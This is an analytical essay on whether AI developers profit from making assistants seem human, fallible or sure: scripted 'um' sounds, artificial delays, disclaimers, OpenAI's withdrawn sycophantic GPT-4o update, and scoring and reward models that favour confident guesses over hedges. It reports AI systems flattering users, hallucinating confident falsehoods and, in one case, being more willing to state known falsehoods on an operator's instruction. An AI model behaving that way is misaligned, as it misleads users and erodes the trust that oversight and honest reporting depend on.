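In *Google Duplex*, Leviathan and Matias (2018), who worked at Google, gave several reasons for the system's hesitations. Some hesitations hid the join between two very different pieces of synthetic speech. Others filled a pause while the system was still working, much as people say "hmm" while they gather their thoughts. In Google's user studies, conversations with these sounds seemed more familiar and natural. *Google Duplex* gives no figures and does not report whether anyone liked the system more.

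Scott Huffman of Google gave a similar reason in Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*. He said the hesitations made the conversation more natural, which Google hoped would make it more likely to succeed. He added, "We're not trying to impersonate people with this." A receptionist heard the "um", rather than the Google customer who wanted the haircut. Google gained if the receptionist stayed on the line and took the booking, whether or not they found the caller endearing.

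A few of the hesitations did carry information. When someone said something simple like "hello?", Duplex had to answer almost at once, so it used faster and less reliable processing. Leviathan and Matias wrote that it usually paired this with a more hesitant reply, as a person might after only half understanding. Such a hesitation would indicate that a misunderstanding was more likely. But the receptionist couldn't distinguish it from the same sound used to cover a join in its speech or fill a wait.

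Duplex had a better sign of doubt than the "um" the receptionist heard. It monitored itself for tasks it could not complete, such as an unusually complicated appointment, and signalled to a human operator at Google, but not to the receptionist. The operator then took over. Huffman said about four calls in five needed no such help.

### Hesitation as a design aim

Makers of voice products now publish instructions for producing filler sounds such as "um". LiveKit's *Prompting voice agents to sound more realistic*, a February 2026 guide from a company that makes software for building voice agents, recommends replacing "I can definitely handle that for you" with "Yeah, um so, I can do that, no problem." LiveKit also tells developers to follow every standalone "um" with a 300-millisecond pause and the word "so", because an agent that says "um" and continues at full speed sounds fake.

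The agent in this example is equally able to do the job in both versions. It says "um" because of a style rule, so a customer who took it as a sign of doubt would be mistaken.

The guide also contains a prompt that tells an agent to "remember you are imperfect" and describes it as making the mistakes normal people make. LiveKit presents this as an example of a prompt that usually fails, because language models respond better to sample sentences than to vague descriptions. All of the guide's advice is about speech patterns, not about making an agent get things wrong.

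Other suppliers give similar advice. Phonic's *Prompting guide* describes a voice model that the company has trained "to say disfluencies naturally", including hesitations and repetitions. LMNT's *Prompt engineering* recommends telling language models to use contractions and hesitations, which they otherwise avoid. Agora's *Talking while waiting* describes a more practical use, playing short phrases while a model is working, because users who hear nothing may repeat the question or give up.

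Sesame makes voice companions, for which being liked is closer to the main purpose. Iribe and Kumar (2025), in *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*, wrote that the company had optimised its demonstration voices for friendliness and expressivity, and aimed for natural timing, pauses and interruptions. A reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried the most realistic AI voice companion ever created* credited the realistic effect to "the very imperfections it imitates". This is the reviewer's interpretation, as Iribe and Kumar described human-like conversation as the goal and did not mention deliberate errors.

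OpenAI has given different advice for different products. In its *Realtime API Agents Demo* (2025), OpenAI instructs a sample returns agent for a shop to use a few casual filler words so that its replies feel more approachable. This is the closest any of these companies comes to giving likeability as the reason. Yet in its guide to a later voice model, gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI tells developers to avoid "Hmm..." and "Let me think..." before the agent looks something up, and warns that such phrases, used badly, make the wait seem longer. It prefers "I'll check that order now."

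Then in July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live, a voice model that can listen and speak at once. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) presents "mhmm" and "yeah" as signs that the system is paying attention, but lists gaps in fluency in some languages as a limitation OpenAI is working to fix. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* includes a sample character for brainstorming who speaks with "little thinking pauses". So OpenAI wants some characters to hesitate, but treats unplanned hesitations as defects.

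Developers do add human-like hesitations on purpose, which supports part of the fourth claim. They usually say they do this to make the AI sound natural or to keep a conversation going. Sounding natural can differ from being liked, since people liked the faulty NAO robot more than the faultless one without finding it more human.

### What hesitations and delays cost

The experiments on pratfalls and corrected typing errors gave only patchy support for the claim that small imperfections make people like a machine more. The claim about competence has better support, at least for lapses in manner.

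Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, had people in Ireland play an online game with a voice agent. Player and agent took turns describing a picture in a grid for the other to pick out. The agent spoke fluently with 30 participants and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" with 26. Participants rated the agent before and after the game. Ratings of competence and dependability fell significantly for the fluent agent but not for the hesitant one. Ratings of human-likeness did not change significantly for either.

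On this evidence, hesitating did not lower the agent's perceived competence and may have kept it from falling. But participants gave their first ratings before hearing the agent speak, so these reflect what they expected of such agents in general. The fluent voice then fell short of those expectations. Jacka and colleagues never told participants whether they had picked the right picture, so participants could not find out when a hesitant description was also wrong. With such feedback, they might have begun to treat "um" as a sign that the description could be wrong.

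Delay is another human-like imperfection that a developer can easily add. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with help from GPT-4o, whose replies began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Many participants took a delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some who waited a long time became frustrated or wondered whether it was reliable.

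The researchers' software held back each reply for a set time, so the delay did not reflect any deliberation by the AI. Such a delay can make answers seem better considered without improving them, and because it comes before every answer, it doesn't help users choose between them. The delay also had no detectable effect on participants' behavior, such as how often they wrote new prompts.

Outside the laboratory, people can leave if an AI is slow. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Busy servers sometimes delayed answers for reasons unrelated to their content. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers won no detectable extra votes, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. But the chance that a visitor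 asked a second question was only about 22% to begin with, and each doubling of the time the first exchange took lowered it by 1.3 percentage points. In 4.4 million replies from everyday use of ChatGPT, people were also less likely to continue after a slow reply.

Tan and colleagues delayed the first word, while Chen and colleagues looked at how long the whole answer took. Despite this difference, a developer who added a delay because test users had called slow replies thoughtful might lose conversations as a result.

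A delay may be unnecessary anyway. The French website sometimes had a stored answer to a visitor's question, and a random draw decided whether to show it at once or have the model write a new one, which the visitor watched appear word by word. Across 265 texts that were shown both ways, the same text won an average of 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared word by word and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. Perceived competence therefore depends a good deal on presentation. The benefit apparently came from watching the answer take shape, since extra waiting added nothing.

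Candid admissions and real errors cost developers more than an "um" does. A hedge that stops users from accepting a wrong answer would still look like a loss to a company that counts how often they accept its product's suggestions. Real errors cost money more directly, because people bid less for the AI drawing tool when they had seen it fail more often. Developers can therefore hope to profit from an "um", but they have no reason to expect to profit from mistakes.

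### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer acting on what users like involved sycophancy rather than added flaws. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with people too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the developer scores the model's responses to a prompt, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened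 the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the checks before release looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

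OpenAI's withdrawn update is good evidence that being liked can get a version of a model released, but much weaker evidence that being liked brings lasting use or revenue. OpenAI's trials recorded usage patterns as well as ratings, but its account gives no figures for either. Despite the favourable early ratings, the company made an embarrassing withdrawal before anyone could see the update's effect on long-term use.

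The case also shows a pull towards being agreeable rather than seeming fallible. The update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model's agreement gives users less reason to look for mistakes, whether their own or the model's. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could even discourage visible fallibility because, as OpenAI noted, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. An answer with a mistake that users haven't noticed may still get a thumbs-up.

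Companies that make voice products also believe that an assistant's manner affects how much people use it. Iribe and Kumar wrote that an assistant with only a neutral tone struggles to find a permanent place in people's lives after the novelty wears off, but they gave no data on how long people keep using such assistants. In their listening test, 80 people judged whether Sesame's speech or a human recording sounded more human, or fit better as the next line of a conversation. Neither question measures liking or continued use. OpenAI reported that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to its predecessor after conversations of five to ten minutes. But GPT-Live also interrupted less, reasoned better and could do other work while it talked, so it is unclear how much of the preference was due to its saying "mhmm".

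People may also keep using a system because it is useful, as Rhonda did in Beacock and colleagues' diary study. To test properly whether hesitations keep people using an assistant, a company would randomly assign customers to the same assistant with or without them, then compare how many in each group were still using it months later. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT by voice or dictation, so OpenAI could easily run such a test and may have done so without publishing the result.

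### Lower expectations and blame

A developer might gain from admitting that its system makes mistakes even if nobody liked the system more for it. People who expect mistakes may mind them less. And if a notice has told them to check for mistakes, one they missed looks partly like their own fault.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot built to pass as human, shows how lowered expectations can help a program. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with weak English, and in one contest it convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, argue that this character made people readier to forgive its bad grammar and its ignorance. The typing mistakes were deliberate, and they gave people an innocent explanation for the program's real ignorance.

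Present-day chatbots may benefit similarly without a disguise. Sal, the medical student in the diary study, expected so little of his chatbot that he thought no less of it when it invented a figure.

A notice such as "Check important information" can shift blame to users by making them responsible for checking. A warning not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice goes further, because if the chatbot recommends a wrong dose, the company can say it warned users against relying on it. Whether a court would accept that defense depends on local law and on what else the company has promised.

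Readers can't tell from a notice's wording why a company wrote it, since a company that cares about its users and one that fears lawsuits could choose the same sentence. The notice's placement is a little more informative. A company that mainly wanted people to rely on its answers appropriately would try to put warnings where errors are most common, or publish error rates by subject. One that mainly wanted protection from blame would prefer a notice that covers every answer, as the big chatbots have. But such a notice is also the cheapest option, and the only one available to a company that doesn't know where its model fails.

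Other evidence counts against blame as the main motive. If companies were keen to shift responsibility, they would hardly have let disclaimers almost vanish from their models' medical answers, as Sharma and colleagues found. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", and promised to explain known limitations whenever it announced an update. (Accepting blame can also be good for a company's reputation.)

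OpenAI's guide to gpt-realtime-2 recommends admitting problems in a way that directly helps the user. When a search fails, the agent should briefly explain what failed, without blaming the customer. If it may have misheard an order number, it should read the number back and ask whether any part is wrong. Unlike an "um" added for style, these admissions appear only when something has gone wrong, and they help the customer see what to correct.

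### Deliberate factual mistakes

Google, Sesame, LiveKit and OpenAI describe changes to how their systems sound, but none of these accounts documents a developer adding factual mistakes to make people like a system more. OpenAI's instructions for a casual manner in GPT-Live instead tell the model to "keep every fact, qualification, and required question". OpenAI also advises that its agents ask about an unclear name or number instead of guessing.

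Published guides are limited evidence. Companies write them to teach outside programmers how to use a product, and a company that planted false answers would be unlikely to mention it there. The lack of any mention can't rule out a secret practice, or an open one at some other company. The guides do show that a developer can make a system sound human, including hesitations, while insisting that it state facts correctly.

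Designers have made machines fail on purpose in other settings. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe computer games in which enemies miss their first shot to show the player where the attack is coming from, or have "horrible aim" to make the player feel superior. Alan Turing imagined a machine that would deliberately make arithmetic errors so that its accuracy would not reveal that it was a machine.

When a video game designer makes an enemy miss shots to please the player, the enemy fails at its main task, so the miss is closer than any "um" to a likeable error in substance. But players like the misses because the enemy is their opponent and its mistakes help them win. Someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine is relying on its help and is worse off when it is wrong.

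A company that wanted its chatbot to seem fallible would have little need to invent mistakes, because language models still make plenty. A persistent error is not evidence that the company wants it, since it may be difficult or expensive to remove. Developers can also introduce errors unintentionally, as happened in the experiment on training models for warmth.

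## Whether training and markets reward sounding sure

Developers may gain more from making an AI system sound sure than from making it seem likeably imperfect. People tend to rely on confident answers, and developers' tests and training methods can favour a confident guess over an admission of doubt. Some benchmarks, customers and published rules instead favour expressing doubt.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

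In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Kalai and his co-authors compare the model to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

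Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Even a poor guess can't lower the score.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold chosen by the examiner. If the chance of being right is *p*, then

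expected score of a guess = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is larger than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the same 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a misprint.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (error costs 1) | Threshold 75% (error costs 3) | Threshold 90% (error costs 9) |
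|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Some human exams, such as India's JEE, have used penalties of this kind, but most tests of language models don't. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a test that rewards guessing can influence a model that never trained on it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

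The published version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment with four leading models of the time and 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each model answer each question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores.

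| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. Most people would prefer that result if they couldn't check the answers, but GPT-5 would have ranked lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

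Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in each benchmark question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Telling the models the rule helped. When a wrong answer cancelled out a right one, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once the rule was included in the question. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

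Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and warned them that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong scores −910. The models in the 2026 experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, perhaps because a model can recognise more easily that it doesn't know an obscure fact than that it has made a mistake in a calculation.

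Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the scoring rule, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic. On the same factual test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than its older o4-mini but had slightly lower accuracy because it abstained more often.

The scoring argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why their guesses sound sure. In a multiple-choice test, "probably B" scores the same as "definitely B". A model could therefore hedge every guess without losing points, so something else must discourage hedging.

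### How preference training discourages hedges

Training on human preferences may be one reason language models sound sure. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges even slightly, the language model can learn to avoid them.

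*Relying on the Unreliable* traced this process in models available in 2023. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions with preference training used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while versions without it used more hedges. The researchers also tested an openly available reward model on answers to questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers that declared certainty, and −1.86 for hedged answers.

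The human ratings behind that reward model were much less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). So raters seem to have mildly disliked hedges without favoring expressions of certainty. They may have had good reason to reject the hedged answers, which could have been worse in other ways.

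In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation for reward models by changing only how the answer was worded. They tested the same older reward model and four newer ones, all near the best available, and compared each model's scores for "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."

A good reward model should prefer a plain right answer to a hedged right answer, and either of these to a wrong one. Among wrong answers, it should prefer the hedged version, but all five reward models preferred the plain one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained with such a reward model could sometimes receive a higher reward for a plain wrong answer than for a hedged right one.

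Developers may be able to reduce the bias with little loss of general accuracy. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from plain answers, and removed it. The reward models then tended to score plain wording higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

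Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias a chatbot would pick up. The largest developers also use their own reward models, which outsiders can't test. The comparison of GPT-3 and Llama 2 models suggests that the bias does carry over, but those models are several generations old.

### Rewarding doubt in training

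Many reasoning models are also trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the exam rule applied directly to the model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this reward often makes models' confidence less calibrated, and proposes one that also depends on stated confidence.

The addition is a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while one given with 30% confidence loses 0.09. If the true chance of being right is 30%, stating 30% loses 0.21 points on average and stating 90% loses 0.57. The model can still guess, but it scores best when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right.

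Mohamadi and colleagues instead train models with a reward that favors abstaining over answering wrongly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer incurs a penalty, and they train a separate model for each penalty size. On difficult mathematics problems, a small model trained without a penalty got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained. The version trained with a penalty of 1 got 6.25% wrong, and the version trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong but abstained on about a third of the problems.

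The next table shows how much each model would be worth to a user over 100 problems, calculated from these results. A right answer earns 1 point, and the number of points deducted for a wrong answer varies by column.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Value if errors cost nothing | Value if an error costs 1 | Value if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 11 | 89 | 77 | −25 |
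| 1 | 88 | 6 | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63 | 3 | 63 | 60 | 35 |

The small penalty is worthwhile because it removes about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. The large one loses 25 more right answers to avoid between three and four wrong ones, which makes sense only when errors are very harmful. Too high a penalty can also make a model useless. In an experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle.

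These results come from small models working on problems with definite answers, but they show that developers can train a model to admit ignorance. Measuring only accuracy would miss most of the benefit, since the model with a penalty of 1 is slightly less accurate than the model with none.

### What developers promise and what their models do

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The blogger thezvi lists the rules in the 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, the kind of rule that context can most easily override. The rules against lying, sycophancy and factual errors rank higher.

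OpenAI also ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. As Kalai and colleagues point out, such a ranking is vague. It fits both a threshold of 10%, at which a model with 30% confidence should guess, and a threshold of 90%, at which it should abstain. In March 2026 OpenAI published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). These tests can check for the Spec's defaults on honesty and factuality, but those defaults don't specify how sure a model should be before it answers.

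Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for the Claude models. The company tests models against it and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the honesty standard includes "expressing appropriate uncertainty; not guessing when confidence is low".

Later models have not moved steadily towards that standard. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less hallucination and sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. But in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

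If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as is common, then slightly more than half of the additional answers were wrong. Mythos 5.1 would still rank above Mythos 5 on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. One would expect this pattern if accuracy guided development, although nothing in the card indicates that Anthropic was aiming for it.

Some benchmarks now report hallucinations separately from accuracy. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates from one of them, AA-Omniscience, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all since superseded. It also lists GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57% and concludes that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That ratio can't be right, because it treats both percentages as shares of the same questions, and they add up to 143%.

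The 86% is presumably the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions that GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly. If so, out of 100 questions it got 57 right, answered 37 wrongly and declined about 6, which is roughly two false answers for every three correct ones. That is far better than the site's figure, but the model still guessed wrongly about six times as often as it declined. The wide spread between the three models suggests that competition has not forced every developer to adopt the same policy on guessing.

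### Assistants, companions and professional tools

Developers can easily combine a likeable manner with confident answers, as LiveKit's sample voice agent showed. Which of the two matters more depends on what people use the product for and who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

General assistants such as ChatGPT are probably under the most pressure to sound sure. Their developers compete on benchmarks and train on user ratings, and most users never find out when a plausible answer is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that current models often default to confident, fluent answers, and a friendly manner does not offset this. The withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that user ratings reward agreement more than visible doubt.

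An assistant also has to answer questions with very different stakes. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 99%. The same person asks the same chatbot both kinds of question, often without saying what is at stake. A developer could train the chatbot to judge the stakes itself, but models have responded only weakly even when told the exact penalty.

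Customers of AI companions pay largely for a companion they like, so developers are more likely to benefit from adding hesitations and small lapses. Many conversations have no right answer, and people who want company care less about benchmark scores. A companion that sounds sure can still do harm when it gives advice. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people may accept sycophantic advice about relationships or careers, and may come to depend on a companion's approval for their self-worth. Accuracy tests would not detect either problem, and customers who depend on a companion are unlikely to cancel their subscriptions.

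AI developers have the best commercial reason to build tools that express doubt when their customers are professionals, who may bear the consequences of a confident mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six invented citations, and programmers who may release insecure software after trusting code from an AI. In the table of mathematics results, the most cautious model would be best for a customer for whom an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, and an "um" would be of little value to that customer.

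When customers learn whether an answer was right, confident errors may also reduce a tool's usefulness for longer than needless hedges do. In a trivia game from *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants saw after each question whether they had been right to rely on the AI. Early on, one group saw five confident wrong answers, and another saw five right answers with needless hedges. When the wording later became reliable for both, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the result gives a company with repeat customers a reason to prefer excessive hedging to overconfidence.

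But business customers do not always push for candour. A manager who compares products by accuracy would choose the model that solves 89 problems over the one that solves 63, even if employees have to find the 11 mistakes. A company that builds its own service on a model may also want that service to sound sure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow such a company's instructions to say something the model knew was false, when the model judged the harm to be low.

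On balance, the incentive to sound sure looks stronger for general assistants, and the incentive to be likeable looks stronger for companions. Expressing doubt where it is warranted would benefit professional tools most. This ranking rests mainly on who bears the consequences. The evidence shows that some common training methods favour confident guesses, but not that confident products sell better.

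Developers could find out whether the market rewards sounding sure by running the same kind of randomised test as for hesitations. They would give customers versions of a model that abstain at different confidence thresholds, then compare how many customers stayed with each version and how many wrong answers they acted on. Little or no evidence of this kind is public. If hedging drove away casual users but kept law firms, a developer would have good reason to train a separate model for each group and penalise errors more heavily in the one for lawyers.
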